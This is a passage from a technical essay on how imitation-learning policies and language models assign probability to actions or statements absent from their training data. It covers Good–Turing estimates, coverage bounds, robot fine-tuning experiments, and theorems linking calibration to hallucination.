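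Nobody can calculate ε from the record, because p is unknown. Fresh demonstrations can show that an imitator is far from the demonstrator. For example, if the imitator's Q were 15 per cent and only about 5 per cent of fresh replies were new, the total variation would have to be around 0.10 or more. But a match between these two figures wouldn't show that the imitator is close, since two policies may do something new equally often and differ in everything else.

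### Closeness in log loss

For log loss, the way to reach a bound is to merge all the unseen actions into one outcome and all the recorded actions into another. The KL divergence then splits into parts:

KL(p‖q) = M ln(M/Q) + (1 − M) ln[(1 − M)/(1 − Q)] + M·D₁ + (1 − M)·D₂.

D₁ is the KL divergence between the ways the two policies divide their probability among the unseen actions, and D₂ is the same for the recorded ones. Neither can be negative, so dropping them leaves a lower bound:

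KL(p‖q) ≥ M ln(M/Q) + (1 − M) ln[(1 − M)/(1 − Q)].

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land on "unseen" with probabilities M and Q. It is zero only when Q = M, and it grows as Q moves away from M in either direction.

Suppose we know that the clerk's imitator has a KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms produce). At Q = 0.012, the two terms are 0.0275 and −0.0178, which add up to 0.0097. Just below that value the sum passes 0.01, so Q must be at least about 1.2 per cent. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 6.1 per cent. Looser requirements on the KL divergence weaken both limits:

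| KL divergence at most | Q at least | Q at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 nats | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| 0.05 nats | 0.23% | 12% |
| 0.1 nats | 0.04% | 17% |

Converting the KL divergence into total variation first would lose much of this. The standard conversion, Pinsker's inequality, bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence. For 0.01 nats the bound is 0.07, which allows any Q from zero to 10 per cent.

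When Q = 0, the first term is infinite for any positive M. But with M at 3 per cent, cutting Q to one in a million raises the minimum KL divergence to only 0.28 nats. If M were one in 10,000, the same Q would give a minimum of about 0.0004 nats, which would be very hard to detect in a test. Log loss therefore hardly penalises an imitator for making the demonstrator's rare actions a hundred times rarer, as long as it still gives them some probability.

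The limit of 0.01 nats is again an assumption. We can measure the imitator's log loss on fresh demonstrations, but not how much of that loss would remain if the imitator matched the clerk's probabilities exactly. A high loss may therefore mean that the imitator is poor or that the clerk is unpredictable.

### Matching the demonstrator's reward

An imitator may not need to give any probability to unseen actions if it only has to match the demonstrator's average reward. Take a one-step task in a situation that occurs in the record. The count-based clone gives each action its recorded frequency, which averages p(a), the demonstrator's own probability, over all possible records. The clone's average reward therefore exactly equals the demonstrator's. In the machine operator's case, clones made from records without a stop never stop the machine, but clones made from the other records stop it too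 often, by just enough that the average stopping rate equals the operator's.

In tasks with many steps, the clone loses reward in situations missing from the record, where it picks an action at random. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues that bounds this loss and shows that no other method can do much better in the worst case. So judged by average reward, a policy with Q = 0 in every recorded situation is close to the best that demonstrations alone allow.

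But the average is taken over possible records of demonstrations, and a designer has only one. The average also leaves out any training after imitation. Developers of robots and language models commonly improve a cloned policy with reinforcement learning, which usually can't strengthen an action the policy never tries.

### Keeping the demonstrator's actions within reach

Wagenmaker and colleagues propose coverage as the standard for a policy that will be trained further. Coverage means that q(a) ≥ γ p(a) for every action a. Summing over the unseen actions gives Q ≥ γM. If M is 3 per cent, Q must be at least 1.5 per cent when γ = 1/2, but only 0.015 per cent when γ = 1/200.

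If coverage is γ, the KL divergence is also at most ln(1/γ), because no ratio p(a)/q(a) exceeds 1/γ. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee high coverage, however. If the demonstrator takes an action one time in 10,000 and the imitator gives it a probability of one in ten billion, that action adds only about 0.001 nats to the KL divergence, but coverage is at most one in a million.

The theorem that count-based cloning can fail to cover the demonstrator rests on an example with three actions. The demonstrator takes the first with probability 1 − 4ε and each of the other two with probability 2ε. One version of the environment gives a reward of 1 for the second action only, and the other gives it for the third only. For ε = 0.001, the demonstrator takes each rare action on average once in 500 attempts, so its average reward is 0.002. There is an 82 per cent chance that 50 demonstrations include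 neither rare action, in which case the clone always takes the first action and receives no reward.

At this stage the clone has lost only 0.002 in reward. The larger loss comes later, because the best policy gets a reward of 1 and the clone can't find it. In both versions of the environment, the clone takes the first action and receives zero, however many trial runs it makes. Those runs don't show which rare action gives the reward, so any policy learned from them falls short of the best by at least 0.5 in at least one version. A policy that gave both rare actions even a small probability would eventually try the right one.

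Results for language models are more encouraging. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses a closely related notion of coverage, the probability that a model gives to high-quality responses. It argues that predicting the next word implicitly favours models with good coverage, and that coverage improves faster with data than log loss does. Wagenmaker and colleagues regard this finding as complementary to their own, since the failures they describe arise mainly in small records. This fits the example above, where a record of 5,000 demonstrations would almost certainly contain both rare actions.

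### Why equal noise everywhere is a poor repair

An obvious way to give every action some probability is to mix the clone with a uniform distribution, so that with probability α the policy picks one of the A possible actions at random. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this can be a poor tradeoff, using an environment where random actions are harmful in one place and necessary in another.

In half of all episodes, the demonstrator earns a reward only if it takes the same action at all H steps. The other episodes start in one of a series of situations, each much rarer than the last, where the demonstrator chooses between two actions with equal probability. One of these situations is so rare that a record of T episodes is expected to contain it at most once. With a probability of at least 9 per cent, the record contains it exactly once, and the demonstrator takes a particular one of the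 two actions there. The clone then gives the other action zero probability, although the demonstrator takes it half the time.

Only the uniform noise gives this missing action any probability, and it gives α/A. To stay within ε of the demonstrator's reward, α can't exceed 32ε, because noise loses so much reward in the first kind of episode. Coverage is therefore at most 64ε/A. If the noisy policy must match the clone's own guarantee, whose shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, the permitted noise and the coverage shrink at the same rate. With ten times as many demonstrations, some situation will still appear only once in the record, and the policy will need about ten times as many attempts to find the missing action there.

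### Noise where the record is thin

A better policy would vary its spread with the number of demonstrations in each situation. The posterior policy, the weighted average over all possible demonstrators that gave the clerk's unseen replies 10 per cent, does this. In a situation with T(s) demonstrations, of which T(s, a) show action a, it gives that action a probability of

(T(s, a) + 1)/(T(s) + A).

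Add-one smoothing goes back to Laplace's 18th-century attempt to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It adds one imaginary demonstration of every possible action. With two possible actions and one demonstration, the unseen action gets a third of the probability. After 1,000 demonstrations of the same action, the unseen action gets 1 in 1,002.

Wagenmaker and colleagues don't use this average directly. They mix it with the clone, giving the posterior policy a weight of

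α = 1/max{A, H, log(HT)}

and the clone the rest. For the clerk, A is 200, H is 1 and log 1,000 is about 7, so the weight is 1/200. (For records that are very long compared with the number of actions, they add more than one imaginary demonstration per action, but this doesn't affect the clerk.)

The weight α is small because the mixture has to keep the clone's reward. In a situation with T(s) demonstrations, the probabilities of the clone and the posterior policy differ by at most 2A/(T(s) + A), summed over all actions. The difference is large only where T(s) is small, and a policy that behaves like the demonstrator rarely visits those situations. The possible losses, summed over all situations and steps, include one part proportional to αA and another proportional to αH. Keeping α at or below both 1/A and 1/H limits both parts to the order of the clone's existing loss.

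With this weight, the first guarantee is that the shortfall in reward is of the same order as the clone's. The second, on coverage, is that with high probability every action the demonstrator takes less often than about 1/A gets at least roughly 1/(A + H) of its true probability, ignoring logarithms. For more common actions the guarantee is weaker, and sampling one may take up to A(A + H) times as many attempts as it takes the demonstrator. For the clerk, A + H is about 200 and A(A + H) is about 40,000. These figures leave out constants that are not small, since the proof contains a factor of 64. The mixture can do better than the guarantee. If the clerk uses an unseen reply once in 4,000 requests, the mixture gives it a probability of 1 in 240,000, which is 60 times lower.

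A companion theorem shows that no method can improve much on this coverage without giving up reward. In one example, the first demonstrator always takes the first action, which pays 1. Each of A − 1 others has a different favourite alternative that pays nothing, and takes it with probability 1/(2T) and the first action otherwise. In at least half of their records of length T, the alternative never appears, so the record is identical to the first demonstrator's. A method that covers all of these demonstrators must therefore give each alternative a probability of about γ/(2T), or (A − 1)γ/(2T) in total. If the demonstrator is in fact the first one, all of that probability is wasted on actions that pay nothing.

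To match the clone's guarantee, the waste must stay within a constant multiple of log T/T, so γ can't exceed a constant multiple of log T/A. The result applies to methods that achieve coverage in at least three quarters of records. (The theorem's statement has "at least δ", with δ up to a quarter, but its proof uses 1 − δ.) The two theorems match up to logarithmic factors when tasks have no more steps than there are actions. The limit exists because unseen and excluded actions look alike in the record, and a method that could tell them apart would waste nothing.

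### Four rules on the clerk's record

The table compares four rules on the clerk's 1,000 replies, first with 200 possible replies and then with 50,000. The last column gives the smallest KL divergence each rule could have with 200 possible replies, if M is 3 per cent and the rule is otherwise as good as it can be.

| Rule | Q with 200 possible replies | Q with 50,000 possible replies | KL divergence at least (200 replies) |
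|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded frequencies | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Good–Turing | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| Add-one smoothing | 10% | 98% | 0.037 |
| Posterior mixture | 0.05% | 0.002% | 0.094 |

Add-one smoothing is very sensitive to the list of possible actions. If the designer allows for more ways of wording a reply, so that there are 50,000 possible replies, 49,920 of them are unseen and each gets a probability of 1/51,000. The 80 recorded replies, which made up all 1,000 demonstrations, share the remaining 2 per cent, and the KL divergence is at least 3.6 nats, even though the clerk's behaviour hasn't changed.

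Adding less than one to each count helps, but the right amount also depends on how many replies are possible. To give the unseen replies 3 per cent of the probability, the designer would have to add 0.26 with 200 possible replies and about 0.0006 with 50,000. Choosing that amount requires an estimate of M, from singletons or fresh demonstrations, so smoothing doesn't replace Good–Turing. Other methods, such as back-off smoothing, also use counts from broader contexts to decide which unseen words should get more probability.

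The posterior mixture changes in the opposite direction, because its weight falls as the number of actions grows. Its Q of 0.05 per cent is far below any reasonable estimate of the clerk's M. An imitator with this Q would do something new about once in 2,000 requests, compared with about 60 times for the clerk, and would fail a requirement of 0.01 nats by a wide margin. The mixture is meant to keep each of the clerk's possible replies within reach of further training with almost no loss of reward, not to estimate M, so a much smaller Q is enough.

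### Tests on robots

A robot's action is a list of numbers, and two demonstrations almost never contain exactly the same list, so counting actions doesn't work. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead consider a demonstrator whose actions scatter around an unknown target. The posterior policy is then the clone plus noise, whose size is roughly the scatter divided by the square root of the number of demonstrations. If the scatter is 0.1, the extra noise is about 0.1 after one demonstration and 0.01 after a hundred.

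For real robots, they estimate this uncertainty by training an ensemble of 5 to 100 networks, each on a different random resampling of the demonstrations, and measuring how far apart the predictions are in each situation. They then train the final policy on the recorded actions plus noise of that size. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) gives some support for the idea that separately trained networks show uncertainty that a single network does not. Actions sampled from a single cloned policy clustered tightly, while those pooled from three policies trained on identical data spread more widely.

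Most of the comparisons use best-of-N selection. Each policy attempted the task 1,000 or 2,000 times, and a second network learned from the successes and failures to estimate how promising an action is. During testing, the policy proposed N actions at each step, and the robot carried out the one with the highest estimate. The researchers compared ordinary cloning, cloning with the same amount of noise in every situation, and the posterior method.

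Three of the tasks come from Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. The policies learned from 20 demonstrations for Lift and 300 each for Can and Square, and the results average five training runs with 200 test attempts each. The other 16 tasks are kitchen tasks from Libero, another simulator. There a single policy learned all 16 from camera images and written instructions, with 25 demonstrations per task. The success rates, in per cent, were:

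| Tasks | Trial attempts | Cloning | Constant noise | Posterior method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1,000 | 59.4 | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| Lift | 2,000 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Can | 1,000 | 70.3 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Can | 2,000 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Square | 1,000 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 52.4 |
| Square | 2,000 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 1,000 | 33.1 | 43.1 | 55.1 |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 2,000 | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

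The posterior method beat cloning in every row, but it did not always beat constant noise. On Can, constant noise did better by 2.9 points with 1,000 attempts, although the paper's text describes consistent improvements over both alternatives. With 2,000 attempts, the posterior method led by 2.1 points. Both gaps are about the size of their standard errors, so Can is best treated as a tie. On Libero, the posterior method led constant noise by 12 to 16 points, far more than the reported errors, but those errors come from only a few training runs (three according to the main text, two according to the appendix).

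Before selection, the three methods performed about equally well. On Libero, cloning succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time, constant noise 20.9 and the posterior method 23.5. On Lift, the figures were 71.0, 68.0 and 69.7. Cloning's 71.0 per cent is higher than its 59.4 per cent after selection with 1,000 attempts. Either the learned estimates sometimes rated bad actions too highly, or the two figures come from differently trained policies. The second is possible because some of the Lift experiments used 5 demonstrations and others 20.

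Another experiment on Lift separated two possible benefits of a wider policy, which might collect more informative attempts or might simply offer better actions to choose from. The researchers used one policy for the 2,000 trial attempts and another to propose actions in the test:

| Policy for trial attempts | Policy proposing actions in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Cloning | 68.1% |
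| Cloning | Posterior method | 82.7% |
| Posterior method | Cloning | 29.4% |
| Posterior method | Posterior method | 81.3% |

The gain came entirely from selecting actions in the test. This agrees with the argument for coverage, at least for this task and selection method, because the estimates can help only if the policy proposes an action worth selecting.

The advantage also depends on the number of demonstrations. On Square, with a different method of further training, cloning and constant noise did as well as the posterior method once they had 50 demonstrations. The theory predicts this, because the ensemble's members disagree less as data accumulate, so the posterior method adds less noise. Too much noise hurt performance both before and after further training.

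The team also tested a real arm, a WidowX 250, using ten demonstrations of putting toy corn into a pot. Each policy made 100 trial attempts at that task and 100 at a new one, picking up a banana. The researchers then counted successes in 20 test attempts.

| Task | Cloning, before and after selection | Posterior method, before and after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Corn in pot | 3, then 5 | 7, then 13 |
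| Pick up banana | 2, then 10 | 4, then 16 |

With 20 attempts each, chance alone would produce a final gap as large as the one for corn about 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and as large as the one for banana about 10 per cent of the time. The researchers also tried several settings for each method and reported the best, which makes the results look somewhat better than a fresh test would. These experiments show that a wider spread of actions can make a cloned robot easier to improve, but they did not measure Q or establish how much probability went to actions that the demonstrators would have taken.

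### Where the extra spread should go

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, agree that coverage is needed but object to adding noise to the actions, because that noise is usually independent from one step to the next and the robot may dither instead of carrying out a coherent alternative. They add noise to the policy's input instead. With a little noise, the policy can no longer distinguish between similar situations, so it uses actions from one in another. With maximum noise, its output no longer depends on the situation and reproduces the demonstrators' overall mix of actions.

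A reply that the clerk often gave to complaints but never to refund requests would gain probability for refunds, while a reply that the clerk never gave to anyone would gain little. This raises Q more selectively than adding one to every count, but it relies on actions from similar situations making sense in the present one. Hong and colleagues report better coverage and better results on unseen tasks than with ordinary cloning and earlier methods. They also warn that the overall mix alone is too broad and can make further training slow and unsafe.

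The length of training also matters. *From Prior to Pro* (2026) found that as cloning converged, robot policies gave less probability to good actions and their actions became less varied. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) studied the effect of longer training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeds, averaged over starting positions. If a single attempt from a given position succeeds with probability r, the chance for that position is 1 − (1 − r)^k.

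Pass@1 is the average success rate, and it can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a policy faces two equally common positions and succeeds half the time from the easy one and one time in ten from the hard one. Its average success rate is 30 per cent, and its pass@10 is 83 per cent. After more training, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time from the easy position and never from the hard one. Its average success rate has risen to 35 per cent, but its pass@10 has dropped to 50 per cent because extra attempts no longer help from the hard position.

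Sun and colleagues observed this pattern in simulated robots, where pass@k for large k peaked earlier in training than average success did. They compared an earlier version of a policy with its final version, which had similar average success but different pass@k. For each version, they generated the same number of attempts and trained a new policy on the original demonstrations plus the successful attempts. On a threading task, the new policy succeeded 37.1 per cent of the time when the attempts came from the earlier version and 32.1 per cent when they came from the final one. On the Mug Cleanup task, the figures were 55.8 and 50.2 per cent.

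Stopping still earlier didn't always help. Some much earlier versions had lower average success but higher pass@k, and on some tasks one of these overtook the others after enough reinforcement learning. How widely the imitator should spread its probability therefore depends partly on how much further training the designer can do.

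## How much of it falls on actions the demonstrators would never take?

An imitator that reserves 3 per cent of its probability for the clerk's unseen replies must divide it among 120 of them. Suppose the clerk might one day give six of these replies and would never give the other 114. All 120 have a count of zero in the record, so if nothing else distinguishes them, the imitator gives each the same probability, 0.00025, as Good's method does. The six possible replies get 0.0015 in total and the other 114 get 0.0285, so 95 per cent of the probability reserved for the clerk's rare replies goes to replies the clerk would never give.

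Dividing the 3 per cent unevenly doesn't help on average. If every set of six is equally likely to be the possible one, each unseen reply has a 5 per cent chance of being in it, and the possible replies can expect 5 per cent of Q however the imitator divides it. (M itself is probably below 3 per cent here, because six replies that made up 3 per cent of the clerk's behaviour would almost certainly not all be missing from 1,000 requests. The split is the same for any Q.)

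Log loss only slightly penalizes putting probability on replies the clerk never uses. If Q equals M and the clerk uses the six replies equally often, spreading Q evenly over all 120 adds M ln 20 to the KL divergence, or about 0.03 nats when M is 1 per cent.

### What calibration requires

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses a similar argument to prove a theorem about the falsehoods produced by language models that are at least roughly calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. The paper extends this idea to models that generate statements.

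Sort the actions into bins, so that each action is in exactly one bin. Within each bin B, replace every action's true probability with the bin's average:

p̄(a) = p(B)/|B| for every a in B.

The imitator q is calibrated if it equals p̄ for some choice of bins. Its miscalibration, Mis, is the total variation distance between q and p̄ when each bin groups actions that q gives similar probabilities. In the theorem, each bin holds about the same share of q's total probability.

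An imitator can be calibrated and still give probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. A perfect copy of the demonstrator is calibrated, but so is an imitator that picks uniformly among all actions. An imitator that sets Q equal to M and divides it equally among the clerk's 120 unseen replies is calibrated on those replies, because the clerk gives them an average probability of M/120. It gives that same probability to each reply the clerk would never make.

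The definition applies to the content of a statement, so different wordings of the same fact count as one action. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are calibrated word by word but produce mostly gibberish.

Training on log loss tends to produce at least a weak form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues consider the outputs whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold. If the model gives these outputs less total probability than the training distribution does, scaling their probabilities up a little reduces the loss, and if it gives them more, scaling them down a little does. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore end training with the two totals nearly equal.

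### The lower bound on falsehoods

In Kalai and Vempala's setting, each training document contains at most one statement from a large set, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when. True statements have a positive probability of appearing and false ones never appear, so facts correspond to possible actions and falsehoods to excluded ones. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- Sparsity: the possible actions number at most e^(−s) times the excluded ones, where a larger s means that falsehoods outnumber facts by more.
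- Regularity: given the record, every unseen action is equally likely to be possible, and each has the same expected probability under the demonstrator.

Let X be the imitator's total probability on excluded actions. GT is again the share of singletons among the N demonstrations. For any training method, with probability at least 1 − δ,

X ≥ GT − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N).

The Mis term accounts for miscalibration in the imitator, the term with s for unseen actions that are in fact possible, and the last term for error in estimating M from singletons.

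The proof starts from M and subtracts two amounts that might not reach the excluded actions. First, averaging p within bins can shift some of M onto recorded actions that share a bin with unseen ones. Each recorded action gains at most the average probability of the unseen actions in its bin, and under the two assumptions the expected total shifted is at most e^(−s). Second, the imitator's Q can be lower than what remains by at most Mis, because Mis is a total variation distance.

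Some of Q may also fall on possible actions. The expected amount is the average chance that an unseen action is possible, weighted by the imitator's probabilities. Regularity makes this chance the same for every unseen action, and sparsity keeps it at or below e^(−s). The average shortfall of X below M − Mis is therefore at most 2e^(−s). Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be many times its average, turns this bound into the term 3e^(−s)/δ. Good–Turing concentration then allows GT to replace M.

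The last two terms add up to about half a percentage point when there are a million training statements, a singleton share of 20 per cent, a million falsehoods for every fact, and δ = 0.05. A perfectly calibrated model would then produce falsehoods at least 19.5 per cent of the time. For the clerk's 1,000 replies, the sampling term alone is 17 points, more than the singleton share of 3 per cent, so the theorem gives no lower limit. We didn't need the theorem for the calculation with six possible replies, because we assumed we knew how many possible replies there were.

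The bound can't be raised much in general. Kalai and Vempala describe an imitator that divides GT equally among all unseen actions and the rest equally among all recorded ones. Its X never exceeds GT, and it is nearly calibrated when the record is long. But it copies the clerk very badly, because it would give each of the 80 recorded replies a probability of 1.2 per cent, whether the clerk gave that reply once or 300 times.

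In a related result, *Innovation* (2026) proves that if a model in its setting gives any probability to unseen outcomes, then with high probability it also gives some to false ones. The result does not establish how often falsehoods occur.

### Classification, questions and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues reach a similar bound in their 2025 paper by comparing generation with a classification task. A classifier sees outputs that are, with equal chance, valid examples from the training distribution or invalid ones picked at random, and has to say which is which. Any language model can serve as the classifier if we count an output as valid when its probability under the model exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of invalid outputs. With V valid outputs,

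error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − c,

where c is the gap between the model's and the training distribution's total probability on outputs above the threshold.

The factor of two comes from the even mix of valid and invalid examples. The model gives an invalid output above the threshold a probability of more than 1/E, but that output makes up only 1/(2E) of the classification test. For outputs below the threshold, the model's total probability differs from that of the training distribution by at most c. Valid outputs account for at most V/E of the model's total there, and invalid outputs account for the rest. When facts follow no pattern, the classifier can do no better than chance on the unseen ones, so it misclassifies about half of the missing mass. Doubling this gives M again.

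This approach makes it possible to include questions and the answer "I don't know". A singleton is now a question that the training data answer exactly once, not counting "I don't know". If each unseen question has one correct answer, equally likely to be any of the candidates, then with 99 per cent probability

error rate ≥ singleton share − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − c,

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, E is 364 and the second term is about half a point. With 100 million training examples, the third is about 1.5 points, so a singleton share of 20 per cent implies an error rate of at least 18 per cent, less c. The 2024 theorem would subtract 82 points for sparsity at the same confidence, because 364 falsehoods per fact is not enough for it.

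These bounds concern models trained only to match their data. Developers then train them further, and Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests encourage guessing at this stage. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is better than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know".

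"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 per cent sure. A model trained for tests without this penalty would benefit from guessing, but the paper doesn't report an experiment in which different scoring reduced errors.

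### When a rule separates possible from excluded

Both theorems assume that the seen facts give no information about which unseen ones are true. Many demonstrators follow rules that violate this assumption. Suppose all 114 excluded replies offer to refund more than the customer paid, and the six possible ones don't. If the record contains hundreds of refunds and none exceeds the payment, an imitator may learn the rule and give all of Q to the six. If it does, and Q equals M, it is calibrated on the unseen replies, because the average probability is M/6 in one bin and zero in the other. X is then zero however many singletons the record contains.

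The proof fails at the step that gives every unseen action the same small chance of being possible. Kalai and Vempala let these chances differ somewhat by multiplying the sparsity term by a factor r, the ratio of the highest chance to the average. But if the imitator can identify even one possible unseen action with certainty, r is at least e^s. The multiplied term is then greater than 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

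A rule may also exclude only some of the wrong replies. The table shows how a Q of 3 per cent divides when the imitator gives no probability to some of the excluded replies and spreads Q equally over the rest.

| Excluded replies ruled out | Candidates left | On the six possible replies | On excluded replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0.15% | 2.85% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 108 | 12 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
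| 114 | 6 | 3% | 0 |

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, generalize this table. They study scientific discoveries, meaning true statements absent from the training data. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no probability for discoveries, because under them any unseen statement is almost certainly false. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a set of plausible candidates, each with a chance between α and β of being true given the data. For every unit of probability a model puts on false candidates, it must put between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) on true ones, on average. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, as in the third row of the table, the expected ratio is one falsehood per discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

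The other assumption, that excluded actions greatly outnumber possible ones, is easier to check in some settings. If 60 of the clerk's 120 unseen replies were possible, spreading Q evenly over all 120 would put only half of it on excluded ones. A true-or-false question has as many right answers as wrong ones. In free text, wrong answers usually far outnumber right ones, though the ratio depends on which answers count as plausible enough to include.

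A rule helps only if the imitator can represent it and learns it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so if both sentences are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it must be wrong at least half the time. An imitator that receives the customer's message but not the amount paid would have the same problem with refunds. It could put probability on excessive refunds even though the clerk's rule is simple and the demonstrations always follow it.

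### Ways to avoid the bound

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model need not produce falsehoods. Their example is a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. An imitator of the clerk could likewise pass unfamiliar requests to a supervisor or ask the clerk for help.

If the clerk never said "I don't know", abstaining is itself an excluded action, although the designer may be happy to allow it. If the clerk sometimes said it, a calibrated imitator could say it only about as often. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to retract a statement midway and admit ignorance if its training data contain no such retractions. Abstaining more often than the demonstrators therefore usually makes an imitator less calibrated.

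The count-based clone never takes an excluded action, but it is not calibrated at all on unseen actions. Its miscalibration is at least M, which cancels the singleton share in the theorem. Smaller losses of calibration also occur in practice. Both of Kalai's papers reproduce OpenAI's chart for GPT-4, which shows the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with post-training reducing falsehoods while making calibration worse, though choosing among four options is a different task from generating statements freely.

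Designers can also keep the imitator as it is and check its outputs. A few lines of code can compare a proposed refund with the payment and reject anything larger. Even if a check rejects only 90 per cent of the excluded replies, X falls from 2.85 to about 0.3 per cent, provided the check accepts all possible replies and makes the imitator try again after each rejection. But the check has to use information the imitator didn't have or didn't use. If it only looks up whether a reply is in the record, it rejects all 120 unseen replies and reduces Q to zero.

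Looking facts up in a database can also help. Kalai and Vempala suggest that even a database built only from the training data could be useful, because a model may lack the capacity to store all of that data. But Kalai and colleagues observe that right-or-wrong scoring would still reward a guess when a search finds nothing, as sometimes happens.

### Experiments that vary the share of singletons

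Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before and are small enough to control fully. They used IMDb facts about films, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the singleton share from 0 to 100 per cent by changing how often facts were repeated. They trained each model on 10,000 facts and had it generate 10,000 new statements.

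The error rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent, half as fast as the singleton share. This is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also increased. A bigram model makes errors by joining pieces of different facts, for example by following a film's title with the director of another film of the same name.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies with singleton shares from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and made fewer errors. They then deliberately made the models overconfident by repeating some of the examples. At a singleton share of about 28 per cent, they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times in the last third of training. This cut the smaller T5 model's error rate by roughly 40 per cent. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed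 about the same, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

The same treatment increased errors in both GPT-2 models. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced the GPT-2 models' errors by 8 to 10 per cent, but made little difference to T5's final error rate. The link between singletons and errors is therefore better supported than any particular method of reducing errors. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may produce the repeated facts too often. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the published version, so the peer review was not independent of the theorem the paper tests.

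Uzunoglu and colleagues used larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, and a task where patterns can help. The models had to name an exact material from a set of chemical elements, the desired properties and a crystal structure with the elements' identities removed. They built training sets of 10,000 examples with singleton shares from 0 to 100 per cent, then continued training on 4,000 examples with written reasoning. A singleton here is a set of elements that occurs in only one training example, which is broader than a single fact.

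As the singleton share rose, gpt-oss-20b gave more answers that were absent from the training data. For materials that came from the same database snapshot as the training data but weren't used in training, both correct and incorrect new answers increased. For materials that were in the training data, only incorrect new answers increased, because the correct answers were already in that data.

The result was different for materials added to the database later. Between 98 and 99 per cent of the outputs were new at every singleton share, which left little room for an increase, but the share of correct answers rose. The share of materials that gpt-oss-20b identified at least once in 16 attempts rose from 21.3 per cent with no singletons to 27.8 per cent with only singletons. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the different result to the change in the kinds of material tested, since Good–Turing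 estimates the missing mass only for the distribution that produced the record.

One experiment tested whether variety in the training data was the real cause by fixing the number of distinct element sets at 5,000 and varying the singleton share from 0 to 40 per cent. The number of correct answers still rose with the singleton share. But it stayed roughly flat when the second stage of training was repeated three or five times, which also made calibration worse at high singleton shares. This agrees with the theory's prediction that miscalibration weakens the relationship.

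The scoring probably overstates the errors, because it counts any material other than the one recorded in the database as wrong, even if it has the requested properties. Some of the measured probability on falsehoods may therefore belong to valid answers that nobody has recorded yet.

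## How much do trained networks keep in practice?

A softmax network always leaves some probability on unseen actions. When there are many actions, the total can be large even if the network strongly prefers one that was in the record. Suppose a language model chooses among 50,000 words and gives one word a score (logit) 10 higher than each of the others. Each other word then has e^(−10), or about 1/22,000, of the top word's probability. Together, the 49,999 other words have 2.27 times the top word's probability, or 69 per cent of the total. If the gap is 15 instead, they have 1.5 per cent.

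| Gap between the favourite and the rest | Share of the rest, 200 actions | Share of the rest, 50,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 69% |
| 15 | 0.006% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.00004% | 0.01% |

A real network scores the words other than its favourite unevenly, which raises their total probability. If their scores average 15 logits below the favourite's and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, their share rises from 1.5 to about 10 per cent. About 1,100 overrated words hold half of that share, so the total can rise this much without any single large error.

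Wagenmaker and colleagues chose the spread of their posterior policy, but an ordinary network's Q is a by-product of its architecture and training, so we have to measure it.

### Training on the same text again and again

Demonstrations are usually scarce, so training often goes over them many times. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how this repetition affects small language models with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). One pass over the training text covered about 50 million tokens. Some of the models also had an n-gram memory, which consists of two large tables of trained entries, one looked up by the last two tokens and the other by the last three.

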